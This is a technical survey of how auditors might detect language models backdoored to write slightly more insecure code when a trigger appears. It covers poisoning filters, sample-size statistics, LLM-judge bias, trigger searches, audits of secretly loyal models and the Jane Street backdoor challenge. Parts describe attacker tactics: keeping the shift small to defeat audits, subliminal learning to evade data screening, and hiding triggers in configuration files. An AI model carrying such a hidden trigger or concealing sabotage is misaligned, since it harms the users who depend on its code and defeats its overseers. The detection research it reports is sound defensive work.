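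A small shift would make this problem worse. Gao and colleagues start from completions they know the backdoor caused, but an auditor facing a small shift can't tell which completions those are. If the planted flaws also resemble the model's usual mistakes, tracing either kind could lead to the same files. The auditor would then need to look for something else the flagged files have in common, such as a company name or a single uploader.

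### Screening the data in advance

Screening is harder than tracing because the auditor has no bad completion to start from. Gao and colleagues tried four screening methods on the web-template flaw. CodeQL, a program that checks code for known kinds of vulnerability, missed 47% to 100% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. A language model missed 62% to 89%. Two methods that group files by how far apart a model's internal representations of them are missed 55% to 91%.

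Lamerton and Roger had more success screening with a language model. They mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, drew 100 conversations at random from each mix, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each conversation was as training data.

| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned ones among these |
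|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

They argue that even at the lowest share, one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. But two harmless conversations got the top rating in every sample, so a clean dataset would probably be investigated too. These small samples suggest that the screener gives its top rating to about 40% of poisoned conversations and 2% of harmless ones. At those rates, in a dataset of 100,000 conversations, 100 of them poisoned, it would flag about 40 poisoned conversations and 2,000 harmless ones. Insecure code would also be harder to recognise than these calls for political violence.

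Statistical filters don't need the poisoned examples to look harmful. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, studied one that first trains a model on the suspect data and records the model's internal representation of each example, which is a long list of numbers. It then finds the direction in which these representations vary most, and gives each example an outlier score:

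$$
\tau_j = \left( (R(x_j) - \bar{R}) \cdot v \right)^2
$$

Here R(x_j) is the representation of example j, R̄ is the average representation, and v is the direction of greatest variation. Poisoned examples share a trigger and a payload, so they should lie far from the average in that direction. The filter deletes the examples with the highest scores, and the developer retrains the model on the rest. Versions for code usually combine several directions.

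The team tested this on models that describe what code does. The payload was one fixed, false sentence, and without a filter all the attacks worked every time. With the usual settings, the filter stopped all three kinds of trigger when 1% of the data was poisoned. At 5%, two of the three still worked at least 98% of the time. The team found better settings for most of the attacks, which in one case lowered the success rate from 100% to 4%. But the best settings varied from attack to attack, and an auditor wouldn't know which attack to expect.

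The filter did worse on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model. At 1% poison and with the usual settings, two of the three triggers still worked every time and the third worked 25% of the time, although these round figures probably come from very few test cases. For one of the triggers, the filter removed about 90% of the poison, leaving fewer than one poisoned example in a thousand, and the attack worked as well as before. This agrees with the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, so a filter has to catch almost all of them.

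None of these filters was tested on examples that raise the rate of varied, ordinary mistakes. Such examples would have less in common than examples that all end in the same sentence, so the filters would probably miss more of them.

### When no single example looks wrong

Suppose 1,000 code examples in a training set mention a certain company, and 5% of code like this is normally insecure. An auditor would expect about 50 insecure examples. If someone has planted 30 more, there are about 80, and the planted ones can look so much like ordinary imperfect code that neither a human reader nor a language model could reliably pick them out.

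The total would still be suspicious, because chance alone would produce 80 or more insecure examples only about once in 30,000 tries. This is strong evidence if the auditor compares a hundred companies, but among 10,000 companies, there is a roughly 30% chance that at least one would show such an excess by accident. Counting flaws by topic, which none of the screening methods above does, could therefore reveal poisoning that reading the examples can't, provided that the auditor can guess which topics to compare and can grade the code consistently.

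Even counting flaws would fail if the data contained none. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. In their best-known example, a model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect depends on both models having the same base, which is easy to arrange with open-weight models. Lamerton and Roger warn that methods like this could let an attacker evade dataset monitoring entirely. However, a rise in defects that depends on a trigger may be harder to pass on this way than a general trait like a preference for owls.

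Outside auditors can't screen the training data of most open-weight models, because the developers don't release it. Pythia, a family of research models, is one exception. Its developers published enough for Souly and colleagues to resume pretraining from the halfway point. But a malicious uploader could leave the poisoned examples out of a published dataset, and the surest way to check would be to train the model again.

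## How many samples does it take to detect a small shift when the trigger is known?

An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can give the model tasks with and without it and count the flawed responses. Detecting a rise in the defect rate from 5% to 8% takes about 1,060 responses with the trigger and as many without it. The auditor needs many more if the shift is smaller or if the judge grading the responses makes mistakes. Generating thousands of responses from an open-weight model takes little compute, so choosing the tasks and grading the code are harder.

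### Where the number comes from

The test has two arms, one with the trigger and one without, and the auditor collects n responses in each. As before, q_b and q_t are the true defect rates without and with the trigger, and δ is the shift. The sample size follows in five steps:

1. A single response is either flawed or not, so its variance is q(1−q), where q is the defect rate. The average of n independent responses has variance q(1−q)/n.
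2. The variance of the difference between the two averages is the sum of their variances. Its square root is the standard error, SE.
3. At the usual 5% significance level, the auditor reports a shift if the measured difference is more than 1.96 SE from zero. If the trigger has no effect, this happens by chance in 5% of tests.
4. The measured difference varies randomly around δ. It will pass the threshold 80% of the time if δ is 0.84 SE above the threshold, which means that δ = (1.96 + 0.84) SE.
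5. Writing out SE and solving for n gives the formula:

$$
n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[q_b(1-q_b)+q_t(1-q_t)\big]}{\delta^2}
$$

The 80% in step 4 is the test's statistical power, the probability that it detects a shift of the stated size if there is one.

| Defect rate without the trigger | With the trigger | Shift in points | Responses needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 27.2% | 8.2 | 410 |
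| 19% | 22% | 3 | 2,840 |
| 5% | 8% | 3 | 1,060 |
| 5% | 7% | 2 | 2,210 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 23,500 |

The first row is CrowdStrike's headline result for DeepSeek-R1. With 250 responses per system prompt, that study had only about a 59% chance of detecting a real shift of that size.

Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of responses needed to detect it, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6.5% takes about 3,780 responses per arm, 3.6 times as many as detecting a rise to 8%. The factor is slightly below four because outcomes vary less at a 6.5% defect rate than at 8%. This favours a patient attacker, who gives up half of the extra flaws but forces the audit to collect almost four times as many responses.

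Even with the large sample in the last row, the auditor would see only about 24 flawed responses in one arm and 47 in the other. Detecting a doubling takes about that many flaws whenever the flaw is rare, so the effort depends on how long it takes to collect them. Counting each kind of flaw separately can therefore save a lot of work. If one class of vulnerability rises from 0.1% to 3.1%, about 270 responses per arm are enough to detect the increase.

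The number of responses needed also depends on the error rates the auditor accepts. Raising the power from 80% to 95% takes 66% more responses. Testing only for a rise, instead of a change in either direction, takes 21% fewer. Testing many candidate triggers requires a stricter threshold, and therefore more responses, for each one.

### More tasks or more runs?

The formula assumes the responses are independent. They aren't if the auditor runs each task several times, because a task that produced insecure code once is more likely to do so again. If the two arms use different tasks and each task is run K times, the auditor needs 1 + (K − 1)ρ times as many responses, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. This factor is called the design effect. If ρ is 0.3 and each task is run 10 times, the auditor needs 3.7 times as many responses as the formula gives.

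Tasks that resemble one another cause the same problem. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated clustered standard errors, which account for related questions, on three benchmarks. They were 3.05 times the ordinary standard errors on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, 1.9 times on MGSM, which repeats the same maths questions in several languages, and only 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test. If the standard error is three times as large, it takes nine times as much data to get the expected precision. A set of security tasks made up of slight variations on a few programs could have the same problem.

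The auditor can avoid much of this problem by giving the model the same tasks in both arms and measuring the difference on each task. Hard tasks then raise the defect rate in both arms, so their difficulty cancels out. Suppose a tenth of the tasks produce a defect 41% of the time and the rest 1% of the time, and the trigger raises both rates by three percentage points. With one run per task in each arm, pairing reduces the number of tasks needed from 1,060 to about 800. Pairing works when the trigger is a phrase, but not when it is the subject of the task.

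Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for one model with and without a trigger:

$$
n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[\omega^2+\sigma_b^2/K+\sigma_t^2/K\big]}{\delta^2}
$$

Here n is the number of tasks and K is the number of runs of each task in each arm. The two σ² terms are the average random variation between runs of the same task, without and with the trigger. The remaining term, ω², measures how much the shift varies from task to task. Increasing K reduces the contribution of the σ² terms but not that of ω².

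The next table applies this formula to two triggers that both raise the overall rate from 5% to 8%. The first adds three percentage points on every task. The second adds 30 percentage points on a tenth of the tasks and nothing on the others.

| Runs per task in each arm | Tasks needed, even shift | Tasks needed, concentrated shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,060 | 1,060 |
| 10 | 106 | 170 |
| 100 | 11 | 80 |

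With the concentrated shift, a test that runs each task 100 times needs about 8,000 responses per arm, and it needs at least about 70 tasks no matter how many times each is run. A weak backdoor may well be concentrated, as one of Hu and colleagues' backdoors was. An auditor who doesn't know how evenly a trigger affects different tasks should therefore use many tasks and run each only a few times.

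Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness, because this changes the behaviour under study. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. If the trigger makes the insecure option more likely but never the most likely, the test will miss a shift that is still present in the model people use.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. An auditor whose standard errors were that far off would get false alarms in about 24% to 43% of tests instead of 5%. The same paper uses a null test as a check, comparing two samples from the same model under the same conditions. An auditor could do this with two batches of untriggered responses, and if "significant"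 differences turn up much more than 5% of the time, the method is faulty. *evalci* (2026) describes software that calculates the required sample size and can simulate comparisons in which a shared set of items is harder for both sides.

### Stopping early

If an auditor tries to save effort by repeating the ordinary test as results come in and stopping as soon as it is significant, the false alarm rate goes up, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks, the rate rises from 5% to about 19%.

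Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. Abraham Wald developed the classic one during the Second World War. To use it here, the auditor gives the model each task once with the trigger and once without, and ignores every pair in which both responses are flawed or neither is. If the trigger does nothing, the triggered response will be the flawed one in half of the remaining pairs. If the trigger raises the defect rate from 5% to 8%, the triggered response will be the flawed one in about 62% of them.

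The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each triggered flaw multiplies it by 1.25 (62.3% divided by 50%), and each untriggered flaw multiplies it by 0.75. The auditor reports a shift if the score reaches 16, and stops without reporting one if it falls to 0.21. These limits give a false alarm rate of roughly 5% and 80% power. On average, the test ends after about 510 pairs if the shift is real and 450 if there is none, while a fixed-size test that also checks only for rises needs 830. Some audits will take much longer than average, so the auditor still needs to allow for extra pairs.

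### When the judge makes mistakes

Grading thousands of programs by hand is rarely practical, so auditors usually have a language model do it. Two numbers describe such a judge. Its sensitivity is the share of flawed responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound responses that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these numbers distort a measured rate. Applied to flaws, their formula is:

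$$
\text{measured rate} = (\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\,q + (1-\text{specificity})
$$

The last term is the same in both arms, so it cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. The measured shift is therefore the true shift multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1.

A judge that is right about 90% of flawed responses and 90% of sound ones multiplies the true difference in defect rates by 0.8. A true rise from 5% to 8% then appears as a rise from 14% to 16.4%, or 2.4 points. The measured rates also vary more than the true ones, because about two thirds of the responses the judge flags without the trigger are false alarms. Together, these effects raise the required sample size from 1,060 to about 3,510 responses per arm.

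When flaws are rare, false alarms increase the required sample size more than missed flaws do, so a judge that flags anything doubtful is a poor choice. With a judge that misses 30% of flaws but wrongly flags only 1% of sound code, the test needs about 1,900 responses per arm. This is far fewer than it needs with a judge that is right 90% of the time on both flawed and sound code.

If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, they can recover the true rate by solving the formula for q. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Lee and colleagues recommend. It turns 14% back into 5% and 16.4% back into 8%, but it doesn't restore the lost power, because it magnifies the random error as much as the shift. It also requires human-labelled responses. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, estimating a single rate to within about five points takes about 200 labels, even with unlimited machine-graded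 responses. An auditor who only wants to detect a shift can skip the correction, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both arms.

That condition is easy to violate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used language-model judges to compare two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Using the same correction for both models could produce a confident result in the wrong direction. In a simulation where this mismatch was large enough, the shared correction was worse than none.

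An auditor compares a model with itself, so the mismatch should usually be smaller, but the shift is small too. Suppose that the trigger has no effect on the code, but that its name in a comment makes the judge stricter, so that it wrongly flags 13% of sound responses instead of 10%. The measured rate rises by 2.85 points, which is more than the 2.4 points that the real sabotage would have produced. Confirming such a change in the judge would take about 1,770 human-labelled sound responses per arm. Replacing the trigger words in the output with something neutral before judging takes much less work.

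### Comparing whole outputs

To count flaws, an auditor must know what counts as a flaw. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead describes a test for any difference between two sets of responses. The test is meant for people who use an open-weight model through a company's online service and want to know whether the company is running the published version.

The test scores how similar two responses are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If both sets come from the same distribution, two responses from different sets should be about as similar as two from the same set. The test statistic is an estimate of a squared distance:

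$$
D = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]
$$

Here k is the similarity score, y and y′ are responses from the first set, and z and z′ are responses from the second. To find out how large D could get by chance, the auditor can shuffle the responses between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It had to detect quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, and watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights.

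The 250 responses per set are not directly comparable with the 1,060, because quantisation and watermarking can affect every response, while a small shift affects very few. If a trigger replaces 3% of the responses with flawed ones and leaves the rest alone, D is only 0.03², or 0.0009, times the squared distance between ordinary and flawed responses. Even in the original experiments, the test had much less power against the mildest kind of quantisation. Counting flaws avoids this problem by ignoring everything else about the response. It is a special case of the same test, in which k is 1 when both responses are flawed and 0 otherwise, so D is exactly δ².

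An approach between the two extremes may be more useful. *AgentProv* (2026) applies this kind of test to an AI agent's choice of tools instead of its text. An auditor could likewise sort responses by type of flaw and compare the frequencies of all the types at once. This would detect a trigger that makes dangerous flaws more common and trivial ones rarer, even if the overall rate of flaws stayed the same.

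The whole-output test also detects harmless differences. When a prompt names a company, even a clean model may put the name in its comments, so its outputs will differ with and without the trigger. Comparing the suspect model with its base on the same triggered prompts avoids this problem, but the test then detects ordinary fine-tuning. When Gao, Liang and Guestrin fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 code examples, the test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the data, even though the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. A later test by Zhu and colleagues, described in *DiFR* (2025), ranks one response from the suspect model against about 100 from a reference model. It also responds to any difference between the two distributions.

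Whole-output tests are therefore best when the two sets should be identical, such as when an auditor checks a hosted copy against the published weights. They can also work better than counting defects when a trigger slightly changes most responses and nobody knows which defect to look for. But a positive result shows only that the outputs differ, so someone still has to check whether the code got worse.

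### What open weights add

An auditor who has the model's weights can sometimes avoid sampling. Some flaws depend on a single token. In Python's requests library, for example, setting verify=False stops the program from checking a server's identity. The auditor can give the model a half-written program that stops just before this value and read off the exact probability of "False" with and without the trigger. For that program, these two calculations replace thousands of samples. In one of Miller's examples, reading probabilities instead of grading one sampled answer per question removes two thirds of the variance. The remaining variance comes from differences between questions, so the auditor still needs many programs.

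This method measures only one way of making the mistake, in a program that the model might have written differently. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* when they computed the probability of one fixed set of dangerous instructions, because that probability excluded every other wording of the same instructions.

Exact probabilities also reveal harmless effects. Almost any change to a prompt will move the probability a little, even in a clean model, so the auditor has to compare the suspected trigger with ordinary phrases. Some rewordings have large effects. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model rewrite harmful requests 25 times each without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply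 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. Ordinary coding tasks may be less sensitive, because they don't usually involve a learned refusal that a small change in wording may be enough to reverse.

For flaws that depend on a whole response, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They first make an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, by adding a fixed vector to its activations. They sample from the altered model and then correct for the alteration:

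$$
\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(y_i)}{r(y_i)}\,h(y_i)
$$

Here p(y) is the probability that the original model gives response y, r(y) is the probability that the altered model gives it, and h(y) is 1 if the judge finds the response bad and 0 otherwise. A bad response that the altered model gives 100 times as often as the original therefore counts as one hundredth of a bad response. Computing these probabilities and altering the activations both require access to the model's internals.

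The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request across 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. If the same reduction held for insecure code, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take roughly 1,200 to 2,400 responses per arm instead of 23,500. But Angell and colleagues didn't test code, and the method's advantage was larger for rarer behaviour, so it would probably be small at a defect rate of 5%. The altered model also has to make the same kinds of mistakes as the original. If the alteration doesn't make the planted flaw more common, most estimates will be too low.

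### Estimating outputs that almost never happen

Other methods deal with behaviour that is rare because few inputs cause it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often a random input makes a small model output a particular next token. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion random inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few to see most of these tokens even once.

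Some methods for estimating how often a model produces a given token search for inputs that produce it, then correct for having favored those inputs, as in importance sampling. Another method records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. In a four-layer model, the best search method was typically wrong by a factor of about five, compared with about 14 for guessing the same number for every token.

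Those figures overstate how well the methods work, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a real auditor wouldn't have these. Without the adjustment, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the recombination method overestimated the probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's own method moves through the space of activations in stages, each closer to producing the token. It was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token. The models in both studies had at most four layers, and Parulekar and Liu warn against treating the estimates as safety guarantees.

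These methods are also poorly suited to detecting probabilistic sabotage. Wu and Hilton suggest that the methods might one day reveal a model that behaves badly only after deployment, provided that bad behaviour is defined so strictly that a model could never do it by accident. Insecure code doesn't meet that requirement, because clean models often write it.

Jones and colleagues tried to predict rare failures in large models from a small test. They estimated the probability of bad behaviour for each of several hundred queries, then extrapolated from the ten highest to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Such forecasts are useful for judging whether a disaster is likely, but far too imprecise to distinguish 5% from 8%. They also assume that the test queries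 and the later ones come from the same distribution, so they can't account for a trigger that appears only in the later queries.

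## How can an auditor search when the trigger is unknown?

An auditor who has no trigger in mind could run the suspect model and a clean reference model on a large random sample of ordinary prompts and compare their defect rates. This is impractical when the shift is small. Suppose the trigger occurs in 0.1% of prompts and raises the defect rate by three percentage points, from 19% to 22%. Averaged over all prompts, the rate rises by only 0.003 percentage points. By the sample-size formula for a known trigger, detecting that rise would take about 2.7 billion responses from each model.

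Detecting the same shift with a known trigger took 2,840 responses per arm, so the auditor now needs roughly a million times as many. About a thousandfold of that increase comes from waiting for the trigger to appear. The rest comes from not knowing which responses it affected, which forces the auditor to average each triggered response with 999 ordinary ones. Even 2.7 billion responses wouldn't show whether a trigger exists, since any fine-tuned model's general defect rate is likely to differ from its base's by far more than 0.003 points.

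Random testing works much better on a backdoor with an unmistakable payload than on one that slightly raises the defect rate. If the trigger occurs in 0.1% of prompts and always produces a fixed string, 3,000 random prompts have a 95% chance of exposing it. But the chance is close to zero if the trigger is a phrase nobody types by accident.

### Working through a list

The auditor can instead list candidate triggers and test each one. With 1,000 harmless candidates and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 would look like triggers by chance. The Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.06. Detecting a rise in the defect rate from 19% to 22% then takes about 8,700 responses per candidate, or 8.7 million in all. The auditor can compare every candidate with the same untriggered responses, and collecting 300,000 of these reduces the number needed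 per candidate to about 4,600.

The number of candidates adds far more to the search than the correction does. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the responses needed per candidate only from 8,700 to about 14,300, but the whole search then takes 14 billion responses. Even a million candidates is a small share of the possible phrases. DeepSeek-V3 has a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, which makes 17 billion possible two-token phrases.

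Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, tested a curated set of phrases and 12,000 random tokens on models with strong backdoors. They looked for any that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests or changed the sentiment of its answers. The planted trigger often ranked near the top, with success rates in the high 90s for two of the models. But many other tokens also worked, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger for harmful answers ranked near the middle. Clumsy poisoning had made the models easy to push into bad behaviour generally. Testing a list that long for a trigger that raises the defect rate from 19% to 22% would take nearly 70 million responses, and many other tokens might still raise the rate too.

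Hughes and colleagues also argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants, because models are full of harmless trigger-like behaviour. For example, "Respond Spanish:" reliably makes a model answer in Spanish. An auditor looking for insecure code already knows part of what the attacker wants, since the payload is some kind of security flaw.

### Candidates from a threat model

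An auditor can also narrow the search by considering the attacker's aims. A small rise in the defect rate helps the attacker only over many triggered tasks, so the trigger is probably something that occurs naturally in the victims' work. Plausible candidates are the names of countries, government agencies and companies, dates after the model's release, and code conventions such as a contractor's naming style or an unusual library. A secret password would be a poor choice unless the attacker could get it into the victims' prompts, perhaps by hiding it in a widely used configuration file.

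CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both tried lists of this kind on real models. Their lists were short, which kept the number of queries down, but they still collected far fewer responses per prompt than are needed to detect a three-point shift.

The number of candidates grows quickly when a trigger has more than one part. Lamerton and Roger consider an auditor who suspects a secret loyalty and tests every combination of a possible beneficiary and a possible activation condition. With 100 of each, there are 10,000 pairs. At 20 automated conversations per pair, the number they used for a single check, testing them all takes 200,000 conversations. They call brute force computationally prohibitive for even a moderately broad search and recommend using a threat model to decide which pairs to try first.

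### Spending less on each candidate

Most candidate triggers are harmless, so an auditor can collect far fewer responses by screening in stages. For example, the auditor could collect 1,200 responses for each of 1,000 candidates, keep the 100 with the highest defect rates, and test those with about 4,200 new responses each. A real trigger has a 90% chance of surviving the first stage. The second stage needs new responses because the survivors' first-stage defect rates were high partly by chance.

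An auditor can also put ten candidate triggers in one prompt, such as ten company names in a project description. If one of them is the trigger, the model's defect rate on that prompt rises, and the auditor then tests the ten separately. This is group testing, which laboratories use to screen pooled blood samples. It fails if the other nine names weaken the trigger's effect. A clean model might also write worse code when the prompt is cluttered, so the comparison prompts need ten neutral names.

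Pooling the *results* of separate prompts is riskier. If ten related names all act as triggers, combining their responses gives ten times the data. If only one does, the pooled shift is 0.3 points instead of three, and detecting it takes about 100 times as many responses as testing that trigger alone.

An auditor can also decide what to test next as the results come in. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, treat this as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and picks any subgroup of inputs to bet against. For a suspected rise from 19% to 22%, each flawed response multiplies the score by 0.22/0.19, or 1.16, and each sound response multiplies it by 0.78/0.81, or 0.96:

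$$
W_t=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{p(Y_k;\,0.22)}{p(Y_k;\,0.19)}
$$

Here Y_k records whether response k was flawed, and p is the probability of that result at the stated defect rate. If no subgroup has a defect rate above 19%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however the auditor chooses the subgroups and whenever they stop. The procedure is Wald's sequential test, except that the auditor may change targets along the way.

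If the auditor always bet on the true trigger, the score would reach 20 after about 1,100 responses. But testing a harmless candidate for 1,000 responses typically cuts the score to about a fifteenth of what it was, so a single running score doesn't work for a long list. A standard remedy is to keep a separate score for each candidate and average them. With 1,000 candidates, one score must reach 20,000 to bring the average to 20 by itself, which takes about 3,500 responses on the true trigger. If the auditor drops every candidate whose score falls to 0.2, the harmless ones use about 600 responses each.

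The table compares these searches for 1,000 candidate triggers, a rise in the defect rate from 19% to 22%, and about 80% power. It excludes the shared untriggered responses, which are assumed to give the baseline rate almost exactly.

| Search | Responses with a candidate trigger | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Test every candidate fully | 4.6 million | The trigger is not on the list |
| Screen all, then retest the worst 100 | 1.6 million | The same |
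| Keep scores and drop candidates early | 600,000 | The same, or a shift smaller than expected |
| Ten candidates per prompt | 460,000 | The trigger stops working among other names |

These figures come from calculations, not experiments. They would all nearly double with a judge that is right 90% of the time on both flawed and sound code.

The evidence that adaptive search works on language models is mixed, and none of it comes from tests on small planted shifts. Zhou and colleagues found that their method beat tests fixed in advance and sometimes reached a conclusion after 20 observations, but only a large failure would show up that quickly. Their guarantee covers only subgroups above a chosen share of all inputs, so it excludes rarer triggers. They also measure each subgroup against an absolute standard, so a clean model could fail on a hard subject.

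*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that concentrating on the most uncertain prompts saved 54% to 84% of the responses on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, when the required refusal rate was 80% or less. In another comparison on the same benchmark, adaptive methods had no significant advantage. The savings came from prompts that the model almost always refused, because a few responses were enough to settle them. Candidate triggers with defect rates of 19% and 22% take many more responses to tell apart. The paper also warns against allocating responses separately to two systems under comparison, because the allocation may cause part of the measured difference, which is another reason to use the same tasks in both arms.

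Adaptive search can also fail to help. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used an automatic signal to choose which variations of a prompt to try next, and found no more confirmed errors than uniform sampling with the same budget. For a known list of groups, *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) picks the queries that most reduce the uncertainty about a disparity, so that a fixed budget covers more groups. This method suits a search for small shifts better than red teaming, which looks for the worst single failures.

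### What behavioural audits have found

Many audits ask the model about its goals, or try to provoke it into showing them, instead of using a list. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report some success with this approach at Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three sabotaging models and flagged neither of two benign ones. But the sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

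Lamerton and Roger had far less success when they audited their secretly loyal models. They tried five techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalties
- writing the first words of its answer for it
- writing the first words of its private reasoning
- prompting it without the usual chat format
- letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well

Each technique used ten prompts, run three times each, for 30 completions per combination of technique, model and level of auditor knowledge. Until the auditor knew which politician the loyalty favoured, the detection rate was 0% for every technique and model. Thirty completions are too few to rule out a low detection rate, since a technique that worked 3% of the time would still find nothing in 40% of such tests. But there were no detections in all 3,150 completions across the seven models, five techniques and three levels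 of knowledge.

Once the auditor knew the politician, the best result was 17% (five completions out of 30), which came from simply asking one of the models. Most combinations stayed at or near zero. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, did no better without the politician's name. When it had both the name and the activation condition, the smallest clean model also produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of the conversations, so such an answer proved little. Swapping in other politicians did help. With full knowledge, the five techniques got a loyal response 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others.

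These audits missed a trigger with an activation rate of about 70%. A three-percentage-point rise in insecure code would be even harder to find, because no single completion would be enough to detect it, even if the auditor happened to use the trigger.

An auditor needs less knowledge to use the output-to-input loops that Hasan and Hossain tested. They started with 20 ordinary prompts, such as "Tell me a joke", and fed each answer back to the model up to ten times. Malicious strings appeared in 23 of 120 combinations of prompt and model, or 19%. Repeating the same prompt ten times produced them in only one combination. The rate per prompt was low, but an auditor can try many starting prompts, and these 20 were enough to flag five of the six models.

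One of those five detections is doubtful because the backdoored Llama-3.2 set off a single alarm, for surveillance, while its clean version set off two by mentioning surveillance in harmless contexts. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain worked that out after seeing the results.

The loop puts the model's own words where the user's would normally go, so the model writes what it expects a user to write. In these models, 80% of the fine-tuning examples had a trigger prompt in that position, so the model tended to write a trigger and then respond to it. Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning at 1% to 3% and say that the method could be much weaker at those rates. A single hit proves nothing when the defect is insecure code. A loop might still suggest candidate triggers if the suspect model keeps drifting to a company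 or subject that its base model never mentions, but this is untested.

### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published three versions of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3, each with a hidden trigger, and invited the public to find the triggers. The challenge also included a small warm-up model. Entrants had the weights and an online service that returned responses and activations. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, one entrant's account, the organisers used about 20,000 GPU hours on the backdoors.

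Of roughly 100 entrants, about 15 solved the warm-up and three fully solved the first large model. Nobody solved the other two large models, and Jane Street has not disclosed their triggers. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarizes the official results and describes the two solved triggers, which were strange. A list of countries and companies would never have included either. In the warm-up, the first 15 digits of pi made the model write out the golden ratio in words. In the first large model, the trigger was a grid of dots and letter Os showing a starting position for Conway's Game of Life, and the model replied with the next position.

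Prompting alone revealed almost nothing. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes an automated assistant that sent the large models a wide variety of prompts and found nothing of interest. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* is by a solver who spent most of a month on prompts and activations, then abandoned both on the last day. The solver then subtracted the base model's weights from those of the first large model and looked for the tokens that the changed weights responded to most. Several contained "O" or ".O". The solver used these tokens to guess the game, with help from Google's Gemini, and confirmed the guess with a small grid. The second large model, given a similar grid, only described a diamond shape.

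For the warm-up, solvers amplified the model's difference from the base model about fivefold, and it produced the golden ratio without any trigger. Pi was then easy to guess, partly because general mentions of pi, not only its exact digits, often set off the backdoor. A leaky trigger like this helps anyone testing a list of candidate triggers, since a near miss may be enough. Both methods compare the suspect model with a clean base, and both led to a payload or trigger that was unmistakable once someone saw it.

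The wrong answers are just as informative. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, announced solutions to all three large models after six weeks and thousands of prompts. One wrong answer was "You are Edward Earth", which a sweep of 84 prompts had singled out and 50 further prompts had confirmed to have a reproducible effect. Another was the date October 2025, which fitted the organisers' known interest in the sleeper-agents research. With each supposed trigger, the model agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused.

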